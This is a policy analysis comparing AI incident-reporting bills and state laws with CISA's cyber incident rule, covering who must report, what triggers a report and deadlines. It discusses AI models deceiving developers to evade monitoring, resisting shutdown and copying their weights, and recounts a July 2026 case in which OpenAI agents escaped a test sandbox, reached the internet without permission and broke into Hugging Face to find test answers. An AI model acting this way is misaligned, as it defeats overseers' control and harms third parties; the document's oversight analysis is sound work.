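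A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose. Anyone can run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning needs little computing compared with the original training but can remove a model's safeguards.

Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold, to fine-tune a model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's total includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, but the bill is unclear about whether a company must count a run that another company carried out. California's law contains almost the same sentence, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests counting only the company's own.

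If businesses that fine-tune a large open-weight model must count the original training run, they all become frontier developers, and the Under Secretary could face thousands of covered companies, many with no expertise in AI safety. If the original run doesn't count, nobody may have a duty to report what a modified model does, because the original developer usually can't observe a model running on other people's computers.

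Moran's bill deals with this case more directly by covering a company that substantially modifies a covered model in a way that causes the model to meet a threshold. The wording is slightly circular, since a covered model should already have met a threshold. But the approach is sensible because it would leave out a company that adapts a model to answer customer emails and include one that gives a model dangerous new abilities.

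The cloud host and the hospital have not trained a frontier model, so neither would owe a report under any of the AI texts. The FRONTIER Act would let them report voluntarily, as members of the public. The Under Secretary "may" review their reports but would have to review every report from a developer. Moran's bill has no way for outsiders to report.

CIRCIA would cover many of these organisations. A hospital with 100 beds would have to tell CISA if an attacker used an AI model to break into its network. If the hospital's own AI software damaged patient records with no attacker involved, the hospital's duty to report would depend on what counts as a cyber incident.

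### AI developers and data centres under CIRCIA

Although none of CISA's proposed criteria mentions AI, the rule would probably cover most large AI developers. They belong to the information technology sector, and a company with more than 1,500 employees and $47 million in annual revenue exceeds the size limit for every industry. A smaller developer would also be covered if it knowingly supplied its model to a federal agency, even through a reseller.

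CISA also proposed to cover any company that sells or maintains "critical software", a category that includes programs with privileged access to computing resources. Some AI agents that operate computers on a user's behalf might fit that description. A laboratory with few employees, no revenue and no product would probably meet none of these criteria.

Data centres have no criterion of their own. Large cloud companies would qualify because of their size and their sales to the government. A small operator that rents space and electricity to a private AI company might not qualify at all, even if the computers inside held the weights of a frontier model. The regulatory tracker PolicyRisk reports that CISA has asked whether to add a criterion for cloud and managed service providers. Such a criterion could close part of this gap.

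A site that hosts open-weight models might qualify too. CISA said that its criterion for federal suppliers would cover open-source code repositories if they know that the government uses them, and the same reasoning seems to apply to model repositories. Hugging Face could therefore have to report an intrusion by an AI system to CISA but have no duty under the FRONTIER Act.

### How far the small number of developers helps

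CISA defined covered entities broadly partly because Congress had restricted which incidents it could require them to report. An AI regime can do the reverse and cover so few developers that Congress could require reports of a wide range of events without overwhelming the office that receives them.

This advantage depends on the computing threshold still covering the right companies, and over time it could cover too many or miss some. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models that are no longer remarkable. The Under Secretary could respond by raising the threshold. But training methods are also improving, so developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate,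 a capability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take a tenth as many about 27 months later.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold is poorly designed. The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose the threshold that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses to work on problems after training, even though more of it can make the same model more capable.

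If the leading developers keep using more computing, the bill will keep covering the most capable models, but it may miss others that are still dangerous. The bill defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that can help someone cause such harm remains dangerous when better models exist, and by then a company below the threshold may be able to build it.

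Congress could keep 10^26 operations as the initial threshold, so that the duty to report begins without a regulation, and let the Under Secretary add models below it that have specified dangerous capabilities. This would combine the clarity of the FRONTIER Act's test with the better targeting of Moran's. Companies would need notice before the duty applied to them, and the Under Secretary would need staff who could evaluate models.

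The harder problem is that developers will not always know what their models have done. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to report an incident begins when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a hospital or cloud company sees the harm and tells nobody, the developer may never learn enough for that duty to begin.

Extending the full duty to everyone who uses a frontier model would recreate CIRCIA's scale problem, probably in a worse form. Many users could not tell whether the model or a bad setup had caused the harm. They may not know which model is inside the software they bought.

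American medical-device law offers a more limited approach. A hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration when it learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, but it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has its own duty to report to the agency. Congress could similarly require organisations that use frontier models to tell the developer about deaths and serious injuries, and leave the developer to decide whether each case was a critical safety incident.

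AI developers could use contracts to require their customers to report incidents to them promptly. Fein and colleagues advise companies preparing for CIRCIA to require the same of their suppliers. Such a term would not bind people who download an open-weight model and never deal with its developer. Developers could adopt it without a new law, but they might prefer not to receive information that triggers a reporting deadline, so Congress would probably have to require it.

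Congress could require cloud companies that host frontier models to report suspected theft directly to the Under Secretary as well as to the developer. This stronger duty is justified because there are few such companies, they have security staff, and they may detect the theft of a model before its developer does. For everyone else, the simplest improvement would be to change one word in the FRONTIER Act, so that the Under Secretary "shall" review reports from the public.

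## Defining the incident that must be reported

CIRCIA requires a report only after an incident has actually affected the victim, and California's AI law mostly requires one only after someone has died or been injured. The FRONTIER Act would require a report as soon as an intruder reached a model's weights. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further and covers dangerous abilities that a developer finds in its own tests. An early trigger gives the receiving office a chance to prevent harm, but it is harder to define and produces more reports that turn out not to matter.

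### The four impacts in CISA's proposed rule

Federal law generally defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually or imminently" jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. In the CIRCIA statute, Congress removed the imminent cases. Under the proposed rule from CISA (2024), a cyber incident is a substantial cyber incident, which a covered entity must report, if it leads to any one of four impacts:

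1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
4. unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider or a software vendor.

The definition of the first impact uses three standard information security terms. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information, integrity means nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means authorised people can use it when they need to. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password breaches confidentiality. If the intruder then deletes files, this also breaches integrity and probably availability.

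Whether a loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of data and how long the problem lasts. CISA would not normally expect a report about a public website that went down for a few minutes, but it might if the website was the company's main service, as with a webmail provider. Lasting access by an intruder would normally count as substantial, and even brief access could count if the intruder reached an administrator's credentials.

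The second impact includes an incident that stops a telephone company from delivering emergency calls, or one that noticeably raises the chance of a hazardous chemical escaping from a water treatment plant. In the chemical example, the increased risk counts as the impact even though nothing has leaked, so an incident can meet CIRCIA's requirement of an actual impact without having harmed anyone.

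Congress did not say how serious a business disruption must be to qualify as the third impact. CISA interprets this impact as requiring some level of significance, because the definition concerns *substantial* incidents, so a temporary need to reroute network traffic would not count. The disruption can be caused by an incident at another company. If ransomware at a medical records supplier stopped a small rural hospital from operating, the hospital would have to report.

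The statute does not qualify the fourth impact either, but here CISA adds no qualifier of its own. Any unauthorised access through a supplier would count, even if the intruder took nothing. Congress had in mind the SolarWinds attack and a 2021 attack through Kaseya, which provides software for managing other firms' computers. Such attacks may do little damage to each victim but reach hundreds or thousands of them, and CISA wants to see how far they have spread. A minor intrusion through a supplier is therefore reportable, while an identical one through a flaw in the company's own code may not be.

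The proposed rule excludes three kinds of event:

- lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant;
- an incident that somebody causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner asked, such as an authorised security test that accidentally takes a system offline;
- a threat to disrupt a system in order to extort money, if the disruption never happens. A company that pays the extortionist still has to report the payment.

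The words "without lawful authority" also exclude some accidents. A hospital that knows its own faulty software damaged its patient records probably doesn't have to report the damage. But it does have to report if it doesn't yet know the cause and reasonably believes an intruder may be responsible.

CISA gives examples on both sides of the line, and several of them make useful pairs.

| Likely to need a report | Unlikely to need a report |
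|---|---|
| An attack makes a service unavailable to customers for an extended period | An attack briefly takes down a public website that provides no critical service |
| Ransomware locks a company out of its industrial control system | Antivirus software quarantines a malicious program before it runs |
| An intruder enters business systems with a service provider's credentials | A phisher obtains one employee's password, but a second login check makes it useless |
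| A tampered software update gives an intruder access, with no known theft of data | An attacker exploits a known flaw, but monitoring catches the activity before it goes far |

A fact sheet from CISA (2024) adds blocked phishing attempts, failed logins and routine scanning to the second group. Neither list is binding, and CISA says each case will depend on its facts.

### The dispute over "substantial" and over harmless incidents

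Before CISA wrote its proposal, many companies and trade associations asked for a high reporting threshold, partly to keep CISA from receiving more reports than it could handle. They suggested requiring reports only for confirmed incidents, incidents that caused actual harm, or incidents that affected an organisation's critical functions. At least one commenter, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, warned that a narrow definition could leave CISA with an incomplete picture of the threat.

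CISA rejected limiting the rule to incidents affecting critical systems, because companies would have had to decide in advance which of their systems were critical, and an attack on an ordinary business system can still stop a company from operating. Congress had told CISA to consider the sophistication of an attack, but CISA decided that it should not affect whether an incident must be reported. Simple methods that work are worth warning others about, and victims often can't tell at first how sophisticated an attack was.

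Critics still found the result too broad. Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* notes CISA's estimate of at least 210,000 reports by 2033 and predicts far more. The estimate looks low. It amounts to about two reports for every three covered entities over the whole period, so CISA must expect many of them never to report. The total depends heavily on how companies interpret "substantial". A cautious company will report doubtful cases to avoid trouble, while another with the same facts may decide that the loss was minor. CISA encourages unsure companies to report anyway or to call and ask, which will probably lead to more unimportant reports.

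The rule does not cover incidents that only come close to causing an impact. CISA had little choice about this because the statute says that a reportable incident must "require the occurrence of" one of the listed impacts. The Department of Homeland Security had proposed a model definition for all federal agencies that covered potential disruption of operations and incidents still under investigation that could reasonably lead to an impact. CISA borrowed much of the model definition but left out both elements. It acknowledged good policy reasons for either approach.

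CISA could raise the threshold above the statutory minimum but could not lower it to cover near misses. If Congress limited an AI reporting statute to incidents that caused actual harm, the agency implementing it could not require reports of near misses either, however useful those reports later proved to be.

### How the AI texts define an incident

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws use the same four basic triggers for a critical safety incident. They differ mainly in whether someone must be hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act uses the term "reportable activity," which covers much more.

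| Event | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury | As in SB 53 | Unauthorised access, theft and credible attempts at theft, including attempts by the model itself |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The same | As in SB 53 | No separate trigger |
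| Loss of control | Any loss of control, which the bill does not define | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | As in SB 53 | Attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access |
| Deception | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, with two conditions | The same | As in SB 53 | Attempts to deceive evaluators or operators |
| Dangerous capability | No | No | No | Cyberattack, weapons and automated AI research |
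| Near miss | No | No | No | Yes, if the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing harm |

The FRONTIER Act's wording comes largely from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). The federal sponsors kept California's triggers but removed the requirement of death or bodily injury from two of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only three triggers for SB 53, but the statute has a fourth, on deception, which requires no injury.

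New York's definition has become narrower. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered several kinds of event, including theft of weights, if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced the text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from Wiley Rein, says the amendments align some key definitions with California's. The definition of a critical safety incident appears to be one of these. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

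Some commentators say that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers require no harm. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions a condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which might seem to contradict them. The text of the FRONTIER Act shows that both are right. The condition appears inside the deception trigger and applies only to that trigger, and an increase in risk is not itself harm. The four triggers therefore work as follows:

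- **Weights.** Unauthorised access is enough. The developer doesn't have to show any harm or any increase in risk.
- **Catastrophic harm.** Harm must have occurred. It probably has to exceed the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, although "harm resulting from" such a risk could also describe a smaller event.
- **Loss of control.** The text has no conditions at all.
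- **Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for tests also applies only to deception. A developer would not have to report that a model deceived it during a test of whether the model would do so, even if the developer expected the same behavior with customers. But the developer might have to report a loss of control if a model broke out of a testing environment, even during a test of whether it could.

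The AI Incident Reporting Act handles tests more carefully. It exempts behaviour only if a test designed to elicit that behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. The third condition makes the exception much harder to abuse, but it requires the developer to predict how the model would act in production, which is difficult.

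### Five cases

The following table applies the definitions to five invented cases. It assumes that each text covers the developer and that nobody dies or is injured.

| Case | CIRCIA proposed rule | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model acts outside its developer's control in internal use | Unclear | Probably | Only if it meets the test for deception | Yes |
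| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's network | The hospital reports, but the developer does not | No | No | Probably, if the attack reveals a serious capability |
| A developer finds a dangerous capability in testing | No | No | No | Yes |
| A theft of weights fails by luck | No | No | No | Yes |

Stealing a copy of an unreleased model's weights causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, and CISA lists the deliberate removal of sensitive data among its examples of reportable incidents. Both federal AI bills would also require a report.

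The state laws would not require a developer to report the theft of a model in itself. If a foreign government stole a California developer's most capable model, SB 53 would require the developer to tell the state only if the theft led to death or injury. By then, the developer might be unable to tell that the stolen model was involved. This is the most serious gap in the state definitions, because a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft.

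The FRONTIER Act's definition is slightly too broad. An employee who opened a file of weights without permission, out of curiosity, would trigger the same reporting duty as a foreign intelligence service. This is a minor problem because the Act covers so few developers.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for its own software engineering, and the model gets outside the developer's control. It gets around a restriction, gains access to computers it had no permission to use, and runs there for several hours before anyone notices.

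The AI Incident Reporting Act clearly covers this because it lists attempts to obtain unauthorised access. The FRONTIER Act probably covers it as a loss of control, but the developer might argue that it never lost control because its staff could have shut the model down as soon as they noticed. The state laws would require a report only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

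CIRCIA fits this case badly. The developer owns the computers and started the model, so it is hard to say whether the model acted "without lawful authority". The exclusion for good-faith actions at the owner's request refers to an "entity", which probably means a person or organisation, not software. Even if the event counted as a cyber incident, it would have to cause one of the four impacts. If the model broke into another company's network, that company could have a much clearer duty to report than the developer.

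Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to prepare a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital's network for a week and costs the hospital $20 million. The hospital would have to report the attack to CISA whether or not the attacker had used AI, because CISA's definition generally does not depend on the method of attack.

The developer would have no duty to report under the FRONTIER Act or the state laws, because the damage is far below $1 billion. The harm would probably be too small even if several patients died as a result. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not require reports of misuse as such, and its clause on circumventing safeguards covers circumvention by the model, not by its user. But the Act does cover capabilities that could materially help attacks on critical infrastructure, and an attack like this may be good evidence that the model has such a capability. The developer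 would also have to find out about the attack before it could report it.

If tests showed that a new model could give people substantial help in making a biological weapon they could not otherwise make, only the AI Incident Reporting Act would require an incident report. Such a dangerous capability is not an incident in the ordinary sense, because nothing has gone wrong.

The government might still learn about the finding in other ways. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would normally have to send the Under Secretary a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and any frontier developer would have to publish its risk assessments when it released the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires large developers to submit summaries on internal use. These reports would reach the government more slowly, and none is designed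 as a warning.

Suppose a thief has a stolen password for the servers that hold a model's weights. An unrelated power cut takes the servers offline before the thief can log in, and the developer then discovers that the password was stolen and changes it. Nobody has gained access, so neither CISA's definition nor the FRONTIER Act applies. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers the event both as an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success and as a near miss.

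The near-miss clause would work less well in cases where it is less clear why no harm occurred. It applies only if circumstances "unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer were the sole reason. A developer can nearly always find some safeguard that may have helped, and it has an interest in believing that its safeguards work. If it concludes that they helped at all, it doesn't have to report the incident under that clause.

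### The vocabulary that AI lacks

Cybersecurity had settled many of its basic terms long before Congress passed CIRCIA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, publishes definitions of confidentiality, integrity, availability, disruption and unauthorised access, and CISA uses them to explain its four impacts. The research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use, so two companies that suffer the same kind of attack can describe it in the same terms. CISA asks for ATT&CK details in the voluntary reporting form it released in November 2026, according to Mascellino.

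Agencies can use the same terms and still define a reportable incident differently. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition. The agencies agree on what it means for a network to be unavailable and disagree mostly about which effects are serious enough to report.

There is no basic agreement on what the terms for AI model behaviour mean. "Loss of control" could mean that a model ignored one instruction, that staff needed an hour to stop it, or that nobody could stop it. "Deceptive techniques" suggests an intention to mislead, but a model that wrongly says it has finished a task may just have made a mistake. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" requires comparing the risk with an earlier level, and developers have no accepted way to measure either.

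The trigger on model weights is the clearest in the FRONTIER Act because its terms come from cybersecurity, where people already know roughly what unauthorised access and exfiltration mean. Two competent developers could easily apply the AI-specific triggers in different ways.

### Narrow triggers or early warnings

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that mandatory reports should have precise triggers tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, because broad definitions would bury important reports among trivial ones and vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would generally leave near misses and other early signs of trouble to voluntary sharing. It also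 warns that companies will share less if what they share voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report.

These companies would have to send most of the reports, so they have an interest in a short list. Their argument about vagueness is still good, and the dispute over CISA's word "substantial" supports it. The argument about volume is much weaker for AI than for CIRCIA. If a dozen developers each sent one report a week, the receiving office would get about 620 a year, whereas CISA expects tens of thousands.

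Leaving near misses to voluntary channels also has a drawback. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, but it has so far operated only among the companies, and the Forum says it is still exploring how to share information with government. Every large developer could therefore know about a near miss without any public official learning of it.

The case for mandatory reports of early signs rests mainly on comparisons with other dangerous industries. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Ortega argues that reporting systems in those fields have clear criteria and also cover near misses or precursors, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. U.S. airlines, for example, must immediately report a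 fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if the aircraft lands safely and nobody is hurt.

Disasters in these industries are rare, so a regulator that waited for them would have very little to learn from. The same should be true of frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's trigger for catastrophic harm will never produce a report if things go well, and the first report it does produce may describe a disaster that several near misses had foreshadowed.

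The Forum's argument combines precision with narrowness, but the aviation example also shows that a trigger can be precise without being narrow. A fire on board is only a precursor, yet airlines can report it consistently because it is easy to recognise. The problem with the precursors in the AI Incident Reporting Act is that many are vague. A coding model that works around a file permission to finish its task is arguably trying to "circumvent safeguards", and a large developer might see many such cases in a day. Leading models may already have capabilities that could accelerate cyberattacks, and the bill doesn't say whether a developer has to report the same capability again with every new version.

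Ortega proposes that the developer write a "national security case" before it releases a model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument is then an incident. For instance, if a developer claims that its model cannot help an ordinary programmer find and exploit software flaws, and somebody then uses the model to do so, the developer has to report it.

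This definition adapts to each model, so Congress would not have to predict everything that might go wrong. But it gives developers a reason to make weak or vague claims, which are hard to undermine, so an agency would have to review the cases for the definition to work. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would not cover the earlier example of a model that escaped its restrictions inside the company.

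### Triggers that reward not looking

A company usually notices when ransomware shuts down its network, but an AI developer may notice a dangerous capability only if it spends money looking for one. The AI Incident Reporting Act makes such capabilities reportable once the developer knows or reasonably believes they exist, but it does not require the developer to test for them. A careful developer would therefore send more reports than a careless one, and might look more dangerous to the Secretary of Commerce and to congressional leaders, whom the Secretary would have to notify of urgent and supplemental reports. The bill limits how the government can use reports against the developer, but this does not entirely remove the incentive to avoid testing.

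The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with deception, since a developer that does little monitoring will catch few models evading that monitoring. But the bill would require large developers to have safety frameworks and annual audits, which would make it harder for them to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Smaller frontier developers would also have to report incidents, but they would not be required to have a framework or an audit.

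Discovery is a problem for CIRCIA too, because thieves can copy data without anyone noticing. But companies have strong commercial reasons to detect intruders, and more mixed reasons to search for dangerous capabilities in a product they are about to sell.

Routine test findings therefore fit better in regular reports, which every large developer has to submit whether or not it has found anything. An unusually serious finding could still trigger an immediate report. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to set thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Congress could make crossing one of those thresholds a reportable event, so developers would know the trigger in advance. The Under Secretary would have to keep developers from setting the thresholds too high, and could do so through the bill's planned regulations on safety frameworks.

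For other precursors, Congress could replace general terms with events that developers can observe. Instead of "loss of control", the FRONTIER Act could list cases in which a model, outside a contained test:

- gains access to computers or accounts that the developer has not allowed it to use;
- keeps running after an authorised person has tried to stop it;
- copies its weights, or tries to copy them, to a place that the developer has not approved.

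Congress could also add credible attempts to steal model weights, as in Moran's bill, and the failure of any safeguard that a developer's published framework relies on. Including safeguard failures would cover many near misses without asking the developer to decide whether luck or its own precautions had prevented the harm.

Such a list would still leave doubtful cases, such as a model that spends a few seconds using an account it should not have had. The Under Secretary could deal with many of them by publishing examples of incidents that must be reported and incidents that need not be, as CISA did, before the reporting duty begins.

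## Setting the deadline and the contents of the report

The American AI laws and bills ordinarily give developers between three and 15 days to report an incident, compared with CIRCIA's 72 hours. The event that triggers the deadline can matter more than its length. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a 72-hour deadline could have fallen on 8 July or 23 July, depending on how much OpenAI had to know before the clock started.

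### How CIRCIA's clocks run

Congress set the 72-hour deadline to run from when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, but did not define the phrase. CISA explained it in the commentary to the 2024 proposed rule. A company that finds its files locked and a ransom demand on the screen has a reasonable belief immediately. In less obvious cases, it may need some preliminary analysis to rule out an innocent cause or see how far the damage extends. CISA expects this analysis to take hours, not days. It also expects technical specialists to reach the conclusion, so a company cannot delay the start of the 72 hours until its executives have met.

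Reasonable belief falls between suspicion and proof. An unusual login at night would rarely be enough by itself, but the same login followed by mass copying of customer files probably would be, even if nobody knew who was responsible.

Other American cyber rules use different starting points. Defence contractors must report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and banks within 36 hours of determining that a serious one has occurred. Public companies must report within four business days of determining that an incident matters to investors. Companies have more control over when the clock starts if it starts with their own determination, so the rule for public companies also forbids unreasonable delay in making that determination.

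CIRCIA's 24-hour clock for reporting ransom payments requires no such judgement, because under the proposed rule it starts when the company, or someone acting for it such as an insurer, sends the money. A short deadline makes sense because investigators have the best chance of recovering a payment soon after it is sent. The FBI recovered about $2.3 million of Colonial Pipeline's ransom within about a month. A company that pays during the 72 hours it has to report an attack can cover the attack and the payment in one report, due when the 72 hours end.

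The company must send a supplemental report "promptly" once it learns something substantially new, including any required information it didn't have at first. If it pays a ransom after its first report, it has 24 hours to send a supplement.

The duty to update lasts until the company notifies CISA that the incident is over and has been fully mitigated and resolved. CISA suggests that a company has reached this point once it has finished investigating, gathered the required information and dealt with the root cause. The notice is optional, but the duty continues without it.

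For a hospital hit by ransomware, the clocks might run like this:

- **Monday, 9 a.m.** Monitoring software raises an alert. The clock has not started.
- **Monday, 3 p.m.** Staff find ransomware on the servers that hold patient records. They now have a reasonable belief.
- **Thursday, 3 p.m.** The first report is due.
- **Friday, noon.** The hospital pays the ransom. A supplemental report is due by noon on Saturday.
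- **Three weeks later.** Investigators find that the intruder copied patient records. The hospital must promptly send another supplement.
- **Two months later.** The hospital finishes its investigation and notifies CISA that the incident is over.

### What a company must report and keep

The proposed rule expands the statute's six items into a much longer list. A company has to provide the following, as far as the information is available and applicable:

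- its identity and contact details, and those of anyone reporting on its behalf;
- the affected systems, with their functions, technical details and physical locations;
- when the incident began, when the company detected it, and how long the intruder had access;
- the effects on its operations, including direct economic effects, and the kinds of information the intruder reached;
- the weaknesses the intruder exploited and the defences that were in place;
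- the intruder's techniques, any malicious software the company has kept, and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for;
- anything that might identify the intruder;
- the company's response so far, including any help from law enforcement or outside firms.

The company must also preserve its evidence for two years after its most recent required report, so a required supplement restarts the period. The evidence includes system logs, forensic files, messages from the attacker, records of any ransom payment and investigators' reports. The company does not have to create new records. The duty begins when the company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred or when it pays a ransom, whichever comes first, so it covers the days before the first report. Defence contractors, by comparison, have to keep copies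 of affected systems for only 90 days.

### Reporting during an attack

Companies and trade associations objected that the people who can describe an attack are usually the ones trying to stop it. They argued that a long questionnaire in the first three days would distract these people and lead them to submit guesses they would later have to correct. Some wanted the 72 hours to start only after the company had confirmed the incident. Others accepted the deadline but wanted the first report to cover only basic facts.

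CISA replied that a company only has to report what it knows at the time and can supply the rest in supplements. The company can also have someone else file the report, such as its law firm, its insurer or the specialists it hired to deal with the attack.

This reduces the guesswork more than the workload. The company still has to go through the whole list to see which questions it can answer, and each later discovery may require another report. CISA could reduce both burdens by requiring a few items at 72 hours and the rest later. It may have done so in the final text, which has not been published.

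### The deadlines in the AI texts

The table gives each AI text's deadline and the event that starts the clock.

| Text | Report due | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Discovering the incident |
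| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Knowing or reasonably believing that a listed event has occurred |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days | Apparently discovery, as in SB 53 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | "Determining" that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary |
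| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

According to CalMatters (2025), California's 24-hour duty applies when a company believes there is an imminent threat. But the text of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces uses "discovers", which may require more certainty. A developer could argue that it had only suspected an incident until it finished investigating.

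The FRONTIER Act uses both standards but applies the stricter one to the less urgent incidents. The 72 hours for reporting an ordinary incident start when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred, but the 24 hours for one that threatens lives start only when the developer "discovers" it. The deadline for the more urgent incidents could therefore start running later. The sponsors could fix this by using reasonable belief for both.

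The bill's ordinary standard also differs slightly from CIRCIA's, because the clock starts once the developer has enough facts to support the belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has yet reached that conclusion. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid reporting by ignoring the evidence.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act. When Governor Hochul announced the agreement to amend it, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. If regulators apply the law that way, developers in New York will have more time to investigate before the 72 hours begin.

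The European deadlines come from two documents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, turns that phrase into specific deadlines:

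- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer then has to update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

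It seems odd to allow more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. One reason might be that a breach can spread quickly to other victims, while it can take time to work out whether a model contributed to a death. But a developer has to identify the kind of harm before it knows which deadline applies, and a single incident can cause several kinds. A rule that required a short first notice by the same deadline for every incident would be easier to follow.

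### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

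| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agent activity causes an outage, but the leaders in charge do not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 11 July | The agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account, without knowing which model was responsible |
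| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents used, and contacts the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its involvement |

It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its post of Thursday 16 July says "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI's chronology of the agents' activity inside Hugging Face ends on 13 July. If the attack ended that day, Hugging Face would have detected it on 11 July.

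If CIRCIA's reporting duty had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, its report would have been due between 14 and 19 July. The later date assumes that Hugging Face formed a reasonable belief only on the day it published, which is very unlikely.

OpenAI's deadline depends on which date started the clock. The next table assumes that each text was in force and that the event qualified.

| Text | If the clock started on 5 July | 19 July | 20 July |
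|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act and RAISE Act | 8 July | 22 July | 23 July |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 10 July | 24 July | 25 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 12 July | 26 July | 27 July |
| SB 53 and the Great American AI Act draft | 20 July | 3 August | 4 August |

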